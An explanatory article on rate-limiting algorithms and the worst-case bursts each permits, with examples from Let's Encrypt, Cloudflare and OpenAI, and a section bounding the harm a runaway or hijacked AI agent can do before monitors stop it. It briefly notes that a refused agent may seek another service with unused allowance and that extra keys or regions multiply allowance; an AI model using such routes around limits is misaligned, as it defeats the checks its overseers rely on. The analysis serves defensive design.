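# Token-bucket, sliding-window and concurrency limits, and the bursts each permits

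## What a rate limit counts and how limits are compared

A rate limit caps how many actions a client may take in a given time. For example, a weather service might let each customer fetch 1,000 forecasts a day and refuse further requests. The client may be a person, a company's program or an AI system acting for someone, and the action may be a page load, a payment or a file deletion. Most rate limits in computing apply to an API (application programming interface), the set of calls through which one program uses another's services. Most of those calls use HTTP, the protocol of the web. The limiter is the mechanism that admits, delays or refuses each call.

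OpenAI's *Rate limits*, the guide to its API, gives three reasons for limiting usage: to stop a malicious client from flooding the service, to keep one heavy user from slowing everyone else down, and to manage the total load on its machines. All three protect the service and its other customers. Whether the same limit also protects people affected by a client's actions, such as the owner of a mailbox that a program is emptying, depends on details that the advertised figure leaves out.

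### Meter, key and rule

The quantity a rate limit counts is called its meter, and the simplest meter is the number of requests. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) proposes a common format for servers to announce their limits. It is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. The draft defines three meters: requests, bytes of content, and requests in progress at the same time. Companies that sell access to language models also count model tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the models read and write and that customers are billed for.

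A service can limit several quantities at once. OpenAI limits requests per minute and per day, model tokens per minute and per day, and images per minute, and a client has to stay under all of these limits. In the guide's example, a customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 model tokens a minute sends 20 very short requests and reaches the request limit with nearly all of the model tokens unused. OpenAI also caps monthly spending, from $100 for the smallest accounts to $200,000 for the largest.

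The key is the identity for which the limiter keeps a count. It may be an IP address (a machine's address on the network), a login, an API key (the secret string that a program presents to identify itself) or a whole organisation. Clients that use the same key share one allowance. The HTTP standards leave the choice of key open. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) mentions login credentials and cookies as ways to recognise a user, and it allows a server to count per resource, across the whole server or across a group of servers. The choice determines whether a client can increase its allowance by splitting itself up. OpenAI counts per organisation and per project, not per user, so a hundred programs that work for one company share that company's allowance. Where the key is an IP address, anyone who can obtain a second address gets a second allowance.

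A rate limit also needs a rule that admits or refuses a call, given the count so far. The common families are the token bucket, which lets unused allowance build up to a ceiling; the window counter, which counts the calls in a stretch of time; and the concurrency cap, which counts the calls in progress. Clients can rarely tell which rule a server uses. A server that followed the IETF draft would announce a quota (L) and, optionally, a window in seconds (W), a unit (the meter) and a key, where the nominal limit is at most L actions per W seconds. The draft has no field for the rule because it puts the choice of algorithm outside its scope. Servers may add their own parameters, and one example in the draft lists "burst=1000" next to a quota of 100 per 60 seconds, but the draft does not define that parameter and clients may ignore it.

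### What happens to a refused call

The HTTP status code for a client over its limit is 429, "Too Many Requests", which Nottingham and Fielding defined in 2012. The response may include a Retry-After header with the number of seconds to wait. In their example, the header gives a wait of 3,600 seconds, and a short message explains that the site allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour. Servers don't have to send the code. During an attack, a server may do better to drop the connection, because even refusals use resources. Some limiters hold excess requests until there is room instead of refusing them, so the client notices only a delay.

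A well-behaved program waits at least as long as the header specifies before retrying. If no time is given, the usual practice is exponential backoff, in which the program waits briefly after the first failure and longer after each further one, up to a maximum number of attempts. OpenAI advises clients to add a small random delay (jitter) so that refused clients do not all retry at once. Resets can cause the same problem, and Polli and colleagues expect that if a daily quota resets for everybody at 18:00:00, all the clients will return at that second.

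Retries can also multiply when an application has its own retry loop and uses a client library that retries too, as OpenAI's official libraries do for many refused calls. If the application makes five attempts and the library makes three for each, one task produces fifteen calls. On OpenAI's API, failed calls count towards the limit per minute, so a client that resends without pausing keeps being refused. Other services may count differently, since the IETF draft lets the server decide how to treat failed requests. OpenAI also returns a 429 error when a client's traffic grows too quickly, even if the client is within its limits.

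### Peak burst and sustained rate

Suppose two services both advertise 60 calls per minute. The first admits a call only if at least a second has passed since the last call it admitted. The second admits a call whenever it has admitted fewer than 60 in the preceding 60 seconds. Both keep to the advertised figure, but a client that has been idle for a minute can get 60 calls through the second service at once and only one through the first.

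What separates them is N(T): the most actions a limiter can admit in any interval of length T, whatever the client does. The words "any" and "whatever" make this a worst case. The client may save up its calls, time them against the limiter's clock and send them all together, and N(T) is what gets through when the timing suits the client best. For the two services, counting each interval from its first instant up to but not including its last, the values are these:

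| Length of interval, T | One call per second | 60 calls in any 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| An instant | 1 | 60 |
| 10 seconds | 10 | 60 |
| 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| 61 seconds | 61 | 120 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 3,600 |

For very small T, N(T) is the peak burst, which is 1 call for the first service and 60 for the second. As T grows, N(T)/T approaches the sustained rate, which is one call per second for both. *There is an IETF draft that aims to standardize RateLimit header* (dotat.at, 2026) gives a client's maximum sustained rate as the quota divided by the window, or L/W. Two limits with the same L and W therefore normally have the same sustained rate, but their peak bursts can differ by a factor of L or more.

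This gap can widen as the window gets longer. Polli and colleagues give the example of a policy of 10,000 units per 1,000 seconds, which is 10 units a second on average. If the server reports that all 10,000 units are available with 10 seconds left in the window, a client that divides the first number by the second will infer that it may send 1,000 units a second, a hundred times the average. They warn that a client might use most of a long window's quota in a much shorter time, by accident or on purpose, and they recommend adding a second limit with a short window.

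An appendix to their draft gives an example of such a stack, with limits of 10 requests per second, 60 per minute and 1,000 per hour on the same user. For any T, the stack admits no more requests than the strictest limit for that T. If each limit holds over every interval of its own length, then N is at most 10 for one second, 60 for one minute and 1,000 for one hour. A client at full speed would use up its hourly allowance in a little over 16 minutes and then have to wait for the rest of the hour, so its sustained rate is just under 17 requests a minute, although the middle limit allows 60.

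N(T) has to come from what a limiter does, because the figures a server announces are only hints. A server may report remaining quota and still refuse the next call because it is overloaded. In one exchange in the draft, a server reports that the client has no quota left and then serves the next request. This is a nuisance for a client that wants to avoid refusals, and it means that an announced limit gives no bound on how much a runaway client could do unless the server enforces it.

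### Why AI agents strain limits set for people

Nottingham and Fielding's sample sets a limit of 50 requests an hour, which suits people. Someone who opens a new page every 72 seconds will never exceed it, and someone who does exceed it reads the message and does something else. But software can send all 50 requests in less than a second.

An AI agent is software of this kind with a language model in charge. jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic* summarizes a study by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, of how much autonomy its users give to agents. The study defines an agent as an AI system "equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". The summary also cites the programmer Simon Willison's definition, a system that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. This loop produces the traffic. The model picks an action, the surrounding software carries it out,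 and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next. Each turn takes at least one call to the model and often another to an outside service, such as a mail server or a trading system, and none of it has to wait for a person.

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can also delegate parts of a job to sub-agents that run in parallel. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that delegates, on tasks that required building a whole program from a specification. On randomly drawn tasks, sub-agents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks. Users may well turn the feature on for easier tasks too, since it takes only a single setting or command. For example, the /swarm command in Antigravity, Google's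 tool for writing software with agents, starts a group of named agents that split up a task, work on it in parallel and coordinate through a shared message board (Google, *Swarm (/swarm)*).

The numbers are far larger inside the companies that build the models. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported in September 2026 that, by Anthropic's own count, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time on its most-used internal platform, as of August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month, or upwards of 370 every second. If both figures cover the same agents, each one made a decision only about every 80 seconds on average. The volume comes mostly from how many agents work at once and from their working around the clock. An average also doesn't show bursts, and an agent that spends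 ten minutes on a long calculation may then send a hundred calls at once.

Refusing a request also affects people and agents differently. A person who has to wait an hour often gives up. An agent's software retries for as long as its settings permit, and when the retries run out, the model may look for another way to do the task, perhaps through a different service with an unused allowance.

### From admitted calls to harm

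Suppose an agent starts to do damage, through a mistake, a hijacking or a bad instruction. Some time passes before a person or an automatic check stops it, and that interval is the response time, R. During R, each key can get at most N(R) actions past the limiter. If the agent, or the group of agents, holds K keys, at most K × N(R) actions get through, and if no single action does more harm than h, then

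harm ≤ h × K × N(R).

Suppose an agent that deletes one customer record per call holds ten keys to each of the two services, which both allow 60 calls a minute per key. If someone stops the agent after 10 seconds, the service that spaces its calls has let through at most 100 deletions, and the service that admits 60 at once has let through up to 600. If the response takes five minutes, the bound is 3,000 for both. The permitted burst matters most when the response is quick compared with the window, while for a slow response the bound depends almost entirely on the sustained rate and the number of keys.

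Different limits hold down different factors. A stricter rule lowers N. Counting per organisation instead of per login keeps K from growing with each new account. If losses are what matter, a limit set in money caps h and N together, because it counts the harm itself. R is mostly outside the limiter's control and depends on who is watching. According to Raj, an automatic monitor checks every action on Anthropic's internal platform before the agent may carry it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. R is effectively zero for an action that the first monitor catches, but it may be hours or days for one that only a later reading would reveal, and N(R) will be correspondingly large. The eight cases ahead range from a certificate authority's quotas to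 a rule for stockbrokers, and they differ widely in which factor the limit holds down.

The inequality holds only if the limiter counts the actions that cause the harm. A cap on calls to a language model is only a loose cap on deletions if one reply can order twenty of them, or if one command can empty a whole folder. In that case, h must include all the harm a single counted call can cause. The inequality also assumes that harm adds up action by action, but a stolen password can lead to losses that the number of calls doesn't reflect. And since N(T) is at least 1 for any limiter that permits an action at all, a rate limit can't protect against an action that is intolerable even once.

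## Token buckets: Let's Encrypt's certificate limits

Let's Encrypt is a certificate authority that issues free digital certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the real site for a domain name and open an encrypted connection. Programs called ACME clients, after the protocol they use, request and renew the certificates automatically. In January 2025, Frank reported in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* that Let's Encrypt served more than 550 million websites, 42% more than a year earlier, and issued over 340,000 certificates an hour.

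Let's Encrypt asked for no payment, contact details or email check, so a client that ran out of allowance could open another account. In 2015 it therefore decided to count certificates per registered domain, the part of a name that the owner buys from a registrar. A certificate for new.blog.example.co.uk counts towards example.co.uk. Domains cost money, so a client would have to pay for each extra allowance.

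### Counting rows in a database

Let's Encrypt's old limiter added a row to a table in a MariaDB database for each certificate issued, recording the registered domain and the date. To check a new request, it counted the rows for that domain within the window, usually a week, and compared the total with a threshold. Checks therefore took more work as the number of past events grew, and the most work for large accounts that had been granted higher limits.

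By 2019 Let's Encrypt had added six more limits. The checks read one table, which records whether clients have proved control of their domains, far more often than any other. In late 2021 the engineers moved most of these reads to copies of the database, which relieved the main database, but the checks still slowed at peak hours. Deleting old rows was slow too, and some of the indexes grew larger than the tables they served. Frank writes that by 2023 the rate-limit code had begun to endanger the reliability of the databases, but the development team had only three permanent engineers and struggled to find time for a complete overhaul.

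Clients complained that a faulty program could use up a week's allowance in moments by repeating one request, and its owner then had to wait days for another certificate. In early 2022 the engineers patched the limit on duplicate certificates so that clients earned requests back one at a time, which cut the wait to about 1.4 days. The patch was a rough token bucket, and the replacement system uses token buckets for all its limits.

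### One credit per action

A token bucket holds at most b credits and starts full. New credits arrive at a steady rate r, and any that would exceed b are discarded. Each action uses one credit. If less than one credit remains, the limiter refuses the action and deducts nothing.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online university textbook on computer networks, gives an example with a capacity of 4 and one new credit every 3 milliseconds. The bucket starts full, and one packet arrives every millisecond. The balance is 4, 3⅓, 2⅔, 2 and 1⅓ when the first five packets arrive, and all of them pass. The sixth, at 5 milliseconds, fails because only ⅔ of a credit is left. The refill alone would have been enough for one packet in that time, and the stored credits covered the other four.

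Let's Encrypt's public documentation, *Rate Limits* (2025), gives the capacity and refill rate of each limit. An order in this table is a request for one certificate, which may cover up to 100 names.

| What the limiter counts | Key | Capacity, b | One credit returns every | Empty bucket refills in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New orders | Account | 300 | 36 seconds | 3 hours |
| New certificates | Registered domain | 50 | 202 minutes | 7 days |
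| Certificates for exactly the same names | That set of names | 5 | 34 hours | 7 days |
| New accounts | IP address | 10 | 18 minutes | 3 hours |
| Failed proofs of control | Name and account | 5 | 12 minutes | 1 hour |

Let's Encrypt advertises the first of these as 300 new orders every 3 hours. In all five rows, the capacity equals the nominal limit L and the refill rate is L/W. The mechanism doesn't require this. pkg.go.dev's *ratelimits* (2026), the published guide to Let's Encrypt's limiter code, describes capacity and refill rate as separate settings. Its sample of a raised limit doubles an account's refill rate to 600 orders per 3 hours but keeps the capacity at 300.

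### What a full bucket lets through

To find N(T) for a token bucket, take any interval of length T. At its start the bucket holds at most b credits, and at most rT more arrive before it ends. Every admitted action uses up a credit and the balance cannot fall below zero, so

N(T) ≤ b + rT.

A client can reach this bound by waiting until the bucket is full, spending all b credits at once and then spending each new credit as it arrives. Since a client can't perform a fraction of an action, the maximum number of actions is b + rT rounded down. A client that starts with a smaller balance B gets at most B + rT.

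For Let's Encrypt's limit on new orders, b is 300 and r is 100 an hour:

| Length of interval, T | Most orders, starting with a full bucket | Most orders, starting with an empty bucket |
|---|---|---|
| An instant | 300 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 316 | 16 |
| 1 hour | 400 | 100 |
| 3 hours | 600 | 300 |
| 24 hours | 2,700 | 2,400 |

As the three-hour row shows, a bucket with a limit of 300 orders every 3 hours can admit 600 in three hours, or 599 if the interval excludes its final instant, when the last credit arrives. The same doubling happens whenever b = L and r = L/W, because b + rW is then 2L. A domain that has had no new certificate for a week can get 99 within the next seven days, although the documentation gives the limit as 50 every 7 days. A reply in *ACME v2 300 new order rate limit per 3 hours*, a thread on Let's Encrypt's support forum, describes all the limits under the old system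 as rolling windows, and a strict rolling window would have stopped at 300. Frank mentions the change in general terms, as an "increased permissiveness" that lets through certificates the old approach would have delayed. The total excess over the nominal rate is never more than b actions, so it matters less over longer periods.

A client can keep its bucket nearly full while placing orders. One that places an order every 36 seconds uses credits as fast as they arrive, so a bucket that started full never drops below 299. The balance falls only while the client exceeds the refill rate. At a steady rate a, greater than r, a full bucket lasts about b/(a − r), so an account that places 200 orders an hour runs out of credits after three hours. This matters for the harm bound in the last section, since a program that has behaved normally for months has its whole burst available when it goes wrong.

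Let's Encrypt uses the same arithmetic over months to find what Frank calls zombie clients, programs that keep requesting certificates they cannot get, often because the domain has expired. They generate nearly half of all order attempts. Each combination of name and account has a bucket of 1,152 credits, which loses one credit with every failure, regains one a day, and refills after a single success. A client that fails once a day never empties the bucket. One that fails ten times a day empties it in 128 days, and one that fails 120 times a day, the highest sustained rate the hourly failure limit allows, empties it in about ten. When the bucket is empty, Let's Encrypt pauses requests for that name until the owner lifts the pause.

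### One timestamp instead of a bucket

A literal implementation of token buckets would need a background process to add credits to millions of buckets, and it would wrongly refuse clients whenever that process fell behind. The generic cell rate algorithm (GCRA) avoids this by storing one time for each key, the theoretical arrival time (TAT), which is when the bucket will next be full. Engineers devised GCRA in the 1990s for telephone and data networks that carried traffic in small, fixed-size packets called cells.

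The algorithm has two parameters. The emission interval E is the time in which one credit returns, 1/r. The tolerance τ is how far ahead of an even schedule a client may run. When an action arrives at time t, the limiter does the following:

1. It compares t with TAT − τ. If t is earlier, it refuses the action, leaves TAT unchanged and can give the client the difference as the time to wait.
2. Otherwise it admits the action and moves TAT to E after either t or the old TAT, whichever is later.

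For new orders, E is 36 seconds and τ is 299 × 36 seconds, or 2 hours, 59 minutes and 24 seconds. Suppose an account with a full bucket places 300 orders at 9:00. Each order moves TAT forward by 36 seconds, so TAT ends at 12:00. Another order at 9:00 fails because the next order isn't allowed until 12:00 minus τ, which is 9:00:36. A bucket would also have regained its first credit by then.

The two methods always agree. While TAT lies in the future, the bucket is missing (TAT − t)/E credits, so its balance is b − (TAT − t)/E. The balance is at least one exactly when TAT − t is no more than (b − 1)E, which is the test in step 1 if τ = (b − 1)E. A tolerance of τ therefore corresponds to a capacity of τ/E + 1. The extra 1 is easy to forget. Frank illustrates the method with one request a second and "a burst tolerance of three requests", which admits three back to back. Setting τ to three seconds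 in the test above would admit four, because the first request needs no tolerance.

Let's Encrypt stores its timestamps in Redis, a fast data store that can automatically delete expired entries. Operations on the MariaDB databases fell by 80%, and reads of the overloaded table fell by over 99%. Checks also became faster, most noticeably for new orders. These figures reflect both the algorithm and the new store, and moving the checks out of MariaDB would have reduced its load under almost any algorithm. The better evidence for GCRA is how little it has to store. It needs only one timestamp per key, however many actions the key's owner has taken, so storage grows with the number of clients and not with their activity. The system held 12.6 million timestamps before the limit on zombie clients began, 26 million a day later, and over 30 million by the end of the week, with no noticeable effect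 on the speed of checks.

Relying on timestamps makes the clock critical. *Rate Limiting, Cells, and GCRA* (2015), a post by a maintainer of an open-source limiter then used by the payments company Stripe, warns that machines sharing a limit may wrongly refuse clients if their clocks drift apart. It suggests that all of them take the time from the shared store.

### Refusing and delaying

Engineers use the name "leaky bucket" for two mechanisms. One is a token bucket in reverse. The bucket starts empty, each action adds one unit of water, and water leaks out at rate r. The limiter refuses any action that would make the bucket overflow. The free space always equals the balance in the corresponding token bucket, so the two admit the same actions, and N(T) is again b + rT. This form is called the leaky bucket as a meter because the water only measures the traffic.

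In the leaky bucket as a queue, the actions themselves wait in the bucket and leave one at a time at rate r. The capacity sets how many can wait. If a client submits 300 orders at once, they leave 36 seconds apart, the last almost three hours after the first. For departures, N(T) is at most 1 + rT, whatever the size of the queue.

A limiter can also delay excess actions and still allow bursts. The token bucket filter described in iproute2's *TC* (2001), the manual for Linux's traffic-control tool, queues packets when the credits run out, up to a set limit. A client with a full bucket still sends its first b packets at full speed, and only the rest wait. To judge the burst, one has to know both b and what happens to the excess.

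Delaying requests takes storage for the queue, which is one reason the textbook chapter calls dropping or marking packets more straightforward than delaying them. If a program queues 300 deletions by mistake, stopping the program doesn't stop the deletions, though any still in the queue can be cancelled. A refused request leaves nothing pending, but the client's software will probably try again.

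### A second bucket for the peak rate

An operator who wants to allow bursts without letting them all through at once can make every action pay into two buckets. A large bucket with a slow refill governs the average, and a small one with a fast refill governs the peak. An action needs a credit from each, so the bound is the lower of the two:

N(T) ≤ min(b₁ + r₁T, b₂ + r₂T).

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives an example with packets. The small bucket holds 1.5 credits and gains one every millisecond, while the large one holds 6 and gains one every 5 milliseconds. On its own, the large bucket would pass six packets at once. With both buckets, a sender with unlimited packets can send them at 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 milliseconds. The large bucket is then almost empty, and the next packets leave at 10, 15 and 20. The small bucket is the stricter limit for about the first 5.6 milliseconds,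 and the large one is stricter after that.

Let's Encrypt has a second layer of this kind. Its load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over its servers, also limit requests per IP address. For new orders they allow 300 requests a second with a burst capacity of 200. If these figures work as r and b, an account that sends 300 orders from one address gets 200 through at once and the other 100 over the next third of a second. That spares the servers a spike, which is the stated purpose, but it would give a person no extra time to react to a mistake. Giving them that time requires a much tighter small bucket. With 5 credits and one more each second, the same 300 orders would take almost five minutes, and the client could still place nearly as many in three hours.

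### How large a burst to allow

The usual argument for a large b is that honest clients send at irregular intervals. The textbook chapter gives the example of a sender that is allowed one packet per millisecond and keeps to that rate exactly until one packet leaves half a millisecond late. Under strict spacing, every later packet must also wait, although the sender never exceeded its average rate. With some stored credit, the sender catches up immediately.

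Certificate orders are less regular than packets. In another thread on the support forum, *New Orders per Account rate limit reasoning*, a developer of CertMagic, a library that obtains certificates automatically, calculated how many certificates one account could maintain at 300 orders every 3 hours. The answer was 144,000, if the account replaced each one after 60 days. This assumes an order exactly every 36 seconds, and the developer pointed out that any variation uses up the burst and leaves a backlog.

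*Rate Limiting, Cells, and GCRA* raises two objections to large bursts under limits that reset once an hour. A buggy script can use its owner's entire allowance immediately, and the server needs spare capacity for short bursts, which goes unused the rest of the time. A token bucket solves only part of this problem. The script's owner regains some allowance within seconds or minutes instead of waiting for a reset, but the script can still use the full allowance at once, and the server still has to handle the burst.

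The burst matters most to the harm bound, b + rR, when the response is quick. If the response time R is shorter than b/r, the time an empty bucket takes to refill, then b is larger than rR. The refill takes three hours for new orders and a week for new certificates on one domain. If someone stops a runaway client after a minute, a bucket with a capacity of 300 has let through 301 orders, while one with a capacity of 10 and the same refill rate would have let through 11.

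The smaller capacity would delay honest clients that order many certificates at once. *Shorter Certificate Lifetimes and Rate Limits* (Hoffman-Andrews, 2026) describes a subscriber who adds 250 new certificates a day to a stock of 15,000. (It gives the account limit as 300 new orders a day, but the documentation gives 300 every 3 hours, which sustains 2,400 a day.) With b = 300, the day's 250 orders can all go out at once. With b = 10, they would take 2 hours and 24 minutes. A nightly job that waits properly can tolerate that delay, but someone setting up 250 customers' websites during the working day probably can't.

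Let's Encrypt mostly allows large bursts. Clients may send requests in bursts up to the full limit or space them out. Let's Encrypt says it wants most people never to need a higher limit and large organisations to be able to grow without asking for one. It also wants renewals almost never to hit a limit, since a site stops working properly for its visitors when its certificate expires. Clients that use its renewal-scheduling service are exempt from all the limits when they renew. Renewals will double as the standard certificate lifetime falls from 90 days to 45 over the next two years, but the limits will stay the same. The subscriber with 15,000 certificates will then make about 500 renewals a day instead of 250, none of which count toward the limits.

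The exception is the bucket of 5 for certificates with exactly the same names. Let's Encrypt says it set this limit low so that buggy systems and software under development do not quickly use up the other limits. People typically reach it by repeatedly reinstalling a client to chase an error, or by deleting the client's saved data each time they deploy an application. Under the current rules, a repeat order for the same names counts as a renewal and is exempt from the limits of 300 per account and 50 per domain, so only the bucket of 5 stops these repeated orders.

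Adding one name to the request gets around the limit on each exact set of names, because the changed set is a new key with 5 credits of its own. Let's Encrypt suggests this workaround to people who are stuck. It can allow this because the changed order is no longer a renewal and draws on the larger buckets. Opening more accounts does not get around the domain limit, which counts orders from every account. One IP address can register ten accounts at once, with credits for 3,000 orders between them, but all ten share the same 50 certificates for any one domain.

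## Fixed and sliding windows: Cloudflare's request counters

Let's Encrypt states its limits as a number of actions per window, but it enforces them with a token bucket, which has no window. A window counter fits that description more closely, and the burst it permits depends on where the window begins and how precisely the limiter records the calls in it.

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of data centres through which website owners route their traffic. Its servers block attacks and pass the remaining requests to the owner's machine, called the origin server. In 2017 the company began to offer rate limiting to all its customers. A customer might allow each IP address 10 login attempts a minute, and an address that exceeds the limit gets an error page. In *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, Desgats explained how Cloudflare compared several ways of counting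 requests and why it chose an approximate one.

### Fixed windows

The simplest limiter keeps one counter per key and sets it back to zero at the start of each window. The trouble comes at the reset. Cloudflare's AI Gateway, a service that passes an application's calls on to AI models, lets customers choose between fixed and sliding windows. Cloudflare's *Rate limiting*, the guide to this setting, uses the example of a limit of 10 requests per ten minutes, with windows that start at 12:00, 12:10 and so on. If a client sends ten requests at 12:09 and ten more at 12:11, all 20 succeed. A client that times its calls more tightly can get the same 20 through in a tenth of a second:

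| Time | Calls sent | Current window | Calls admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:09:59.9 | 10 | 12:00 to 12:10 | 10 |
| 12:10:00.0 | 10 | 12:10 to 12:20 | 10 |
| 12:10:00.1 | 10 | 12:10 to 12:20 | 0 |
| 12:20:00.0 | 10 | 12:20 to 12:30 | 10 |

An interval of length T can overlap at most T/W windows, rounded up, plus one more, and each window admits L calls. With ⌈x⌉ for x rounded up to a whole number,

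N(T) = L × (⌈T/W⌉ + 1).

For a very short interval this is 2L, so the peak burst is twice the advertised limit. The sustained rate is still L/W. To send the double burst, a client needs to know when the window resets, which it can learn from servers that report the time left in the window.

Some limiters start a window at the client's first request instead of at a fixed time on the clock. The Python library `limits` does this, according to its guide, *Rate Limiting Strategies*. This barely shrinks the burst. With a limit of 10 a minute, a client can send one call to start the window, nine more just before the minute is up and ten just after, so 19 calls arrive almost at once.

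The guide's remedy, which Polli and colleagues also recommend, is to add a limit over a shorter window, such as 2 requests per second alongside 10 per minute. If both windows follow the clock, a client can make at most 4 calls in quick succession across a second boundary. It can still make 20 calls around the minute's reset, but they now take a little over eight seconds.

### The sliding log

A more exact limiter stores the time of every call it admits. When a new call arrives, the limiter discards all times more than W seconds old and admits the call if fewer than L remain. No stretch of W seconds can then contain more than L calls. Since an interval of length T divides into ⌈T/W⌉ pieces no longer than W,

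N(T) = L × ⌈T/W⌉.

A client reaches this bound by sending L calls at once and another L as soon as the first ones expire. The service in the opening section that admitted 60 calls in any 60 seconds uses this rule, which enforces the advertised limit literally.

Storing request times takes a lot of memory. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, counts 8 bytes for each stored time, or 8L bytes per client for a limit of L requests. For a million clients with a limit of 100, that comes to 800 megabytes, against 16 megabytes for fixed windows or token buckets, excluding the data store's own overhead. By Guan's count, Desgats's example of 5,000 requests an hour would take 40 kilobytes per client, or 40 gigabytes for a million clients.

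As with Let's Encrypt's database rows, checks take more work as traffic grows. ClassDojo, which makes software for schools, kept logs of this kind in Redis, and the more requests a client made, the more expired entries the limiter had to delete. ClassDojo's *Even Better Rate Limiting* says the limiter could have helped a single IP address overload the service it was supposed to protect. The company replaced the logs with simple counters, and in its tests the load on Redis's processor fell from about 40% to about 1%.

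### The sliding counter

Cloudflare ruled out the log because of the processing and memory it needed. It also rejected the leaky bucket used as a meter, which admits the same calls as a token bucket. Desgats gives two reasons. Customers would have had to set both an average rate and a burst, which are not always easy to tune. Cloudflare also kept its counters in memcached, a simple shared data store that could read a value, write a value or add one to a counter. A leaky bucket needs several of these operations for each request, and another server could change the count between them.

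Cloudflare therefore kept the fixed-window counter and stopped throwing away the previous window's total. If f is the fraction of the current window that has passed, the limiter estimates the recent traffic as

previous count × (1 − f) + current count.

In Desgats's example, the limit is 50 requests a minute. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 so far in the current one, which began 15 seconds ago. The estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. Another request at the same moment would raise it to 50.5. But the contribution of the 42 old requests falls by 0.7 a second, so a client that waits about three-quarters of a second can send one more.

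The formula is exact if the client spread its previous calls evenly over the window. Uneven calls produce the worst case, which this reference, not Cloudflare, derives as follows. Suppose an idle client sends L calls in the last instant of a window. At the start of the next window the estimate is L, so the limiter refuses everything. Once a fraction f of the new window has passed, the old calls count for only L(1 − f), which leaves room for fL new ones. The client has then made L + fL calls in time T = fW. By the end of the new window it has made another L calls, so the next window starts in the same position.

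No other timing does better. At a fraction f of any window, the limiter holds the current count to at most L − (1 − f) × the previous count. The two counts together therefore come to at most L plus f times the previous count, which is no more than L + fL. Each further whole window in the interval adds at most L. For any T,

N(T) ≤ L + LT/W.

This is the token bucket's b + rT with b = L and r = L/W, the settings that Let's Encrypt uses. (A limiter that compares the estimate with the limit before it adds the new call may let one more through.) For a limit of 60 calls a minute, the worst cases are:

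| Length of interval, T | Fixed window | Sliding log | Sliding counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost an instant | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 seconds | 120 | 60 | 70 |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| 60 seconds | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| 61 seconds | 180 | 120 | 121 |
| 1 hour | 3,660 | 3,600 | 3,660 |

The sliding counter allows half the peak burst of a fixed window and stores only one more number. It can still admit twice the limit over a full minute, but only if the client spaces out the second half of its calls.

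ClassDojo's example is close to this worst case. With a limit of 100 requests a minute, a client sends 100 at minute 0.99, and the limiter admits 25 more at minute 1.25, about 16 seconds later. The estimate can also be too strict. If the client had sent its 100 requests in the first 15 seconds and then stopped, a log would no longer count any of them by minute 1.25, but the counter would still admit only 25.

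Shorter counting periods reduce both errors. ClassDojo describes a per-minute limit that uses 30-second counters. The limiter adds the current count, all of the previous count and a weighted part of the count before that. It then admits nothing more until minute 1.5 from the client that sent 100 requests at minute 0.99. A limiter that divides the window into k periods admits at most L calls in any interval of up to (k − 1)/k of the window. With 60 one-second periods, a per-minute limit holds over any 59 seconds, and the limiter stores 61 numbers per client however high the limit is.

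ClassDojo's limiter and OpenAI's API both count refused calls towards the limit. So does the sliding window in Kong's API-management software, according to Kong's *Rate limiting window types*, so a client that keeps sending 12 requests a minute under a limit of 10 stays blocked until it slows down. The sliding counter in Johnston's tutorial, *Build 5 Rate Limiters with Redis* (2026), checks the limit first and doesn't count the calls it refuses. Counting refusals doesn't change the worst case N(T), since a client with perfect timing is never refused. But it can reduce the sustained rate almost to zero for a faulty program that retries without pausing.

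### What Cloudflare's test measured

Cloudflare compared the sliding counter with exact counts on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources. The limiter wrongly admitted or refused about 12,000 requests (0.003%). On average, the estimated rate differed from the true one by 6%. Three sources exceeded the limit by less than 15% and got through, and the limiter blocked no source that was under the limit.

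These results support Cloudflare's choice for ordinary web traffic, but they are little evidence of how well it handles a client that bunches its calls. The estimate is wrong only when the previous window's traffic was uneven, and it affects a decision only when the client is near the limit. A visitor who loads a page now and then is so far below the limit that even a bad estimate leads to the correct decision, so any sample with many such visitors will have a tiny error rate.

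The client in the derivation sends L calls at the end of one window and then every call the limiter will admit. The estimate stays at L while the true count for the last W seconds climbs towards 2L, almost 100% over the limit. The worst source in Cloudflare's test was less than 15% over. Johnston calls the margin of error negligible for most applications, and it is if bunching is rare. An agent that works in bursts may produce this pattern by accident, and a person who knows the algorithm can produce it on purpose. In both cases the client gains at most L extra calls, however long it keeps going.

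### Separate counts in each location

All the bounds so far assume one counter that is always up to date. Cloudflare has never had such a counter and does not promise one in its current documentation. *Rate limiting rules*, last updated in August 2026, describes rules that count matching requests for a key over a period and apply an action once the count is too high. Customers on the free plan get one rule with a period of 10 seconds, while the largest customers can set periods of up to 18 hours. The documentation names no algorithm, so Cloudflare may or may not still use its sliding counter of 2017. It warns that the rules "are not designed to allow a precise number of requests" to reach the origin server.

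In 2017, Cloudflare chose to count requests separately in each data centre. A central store would have taken too long to contact from distant data centres, and a failure there would have affected all of them. Separate counts work well for limits per IP address, because Cloudflare announces the same address for a website from all its locations, and internet routing normally takes all traffic from one visitor to the same nearby data centre.

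For other keys it works less well. According to Cloudflare's *Request rate calculation*, data centres share counters only if they belong to the same geographical location. If a company's agents run in five regions and use one API key, a limit per API key can give them five allowances, which multiplies N(T) by five. Vercel's *WAF Rate Limiting* similarly warns customers of Vercel, a web application host, that traffic for one key across several regions can exceed the limit set for any one region.

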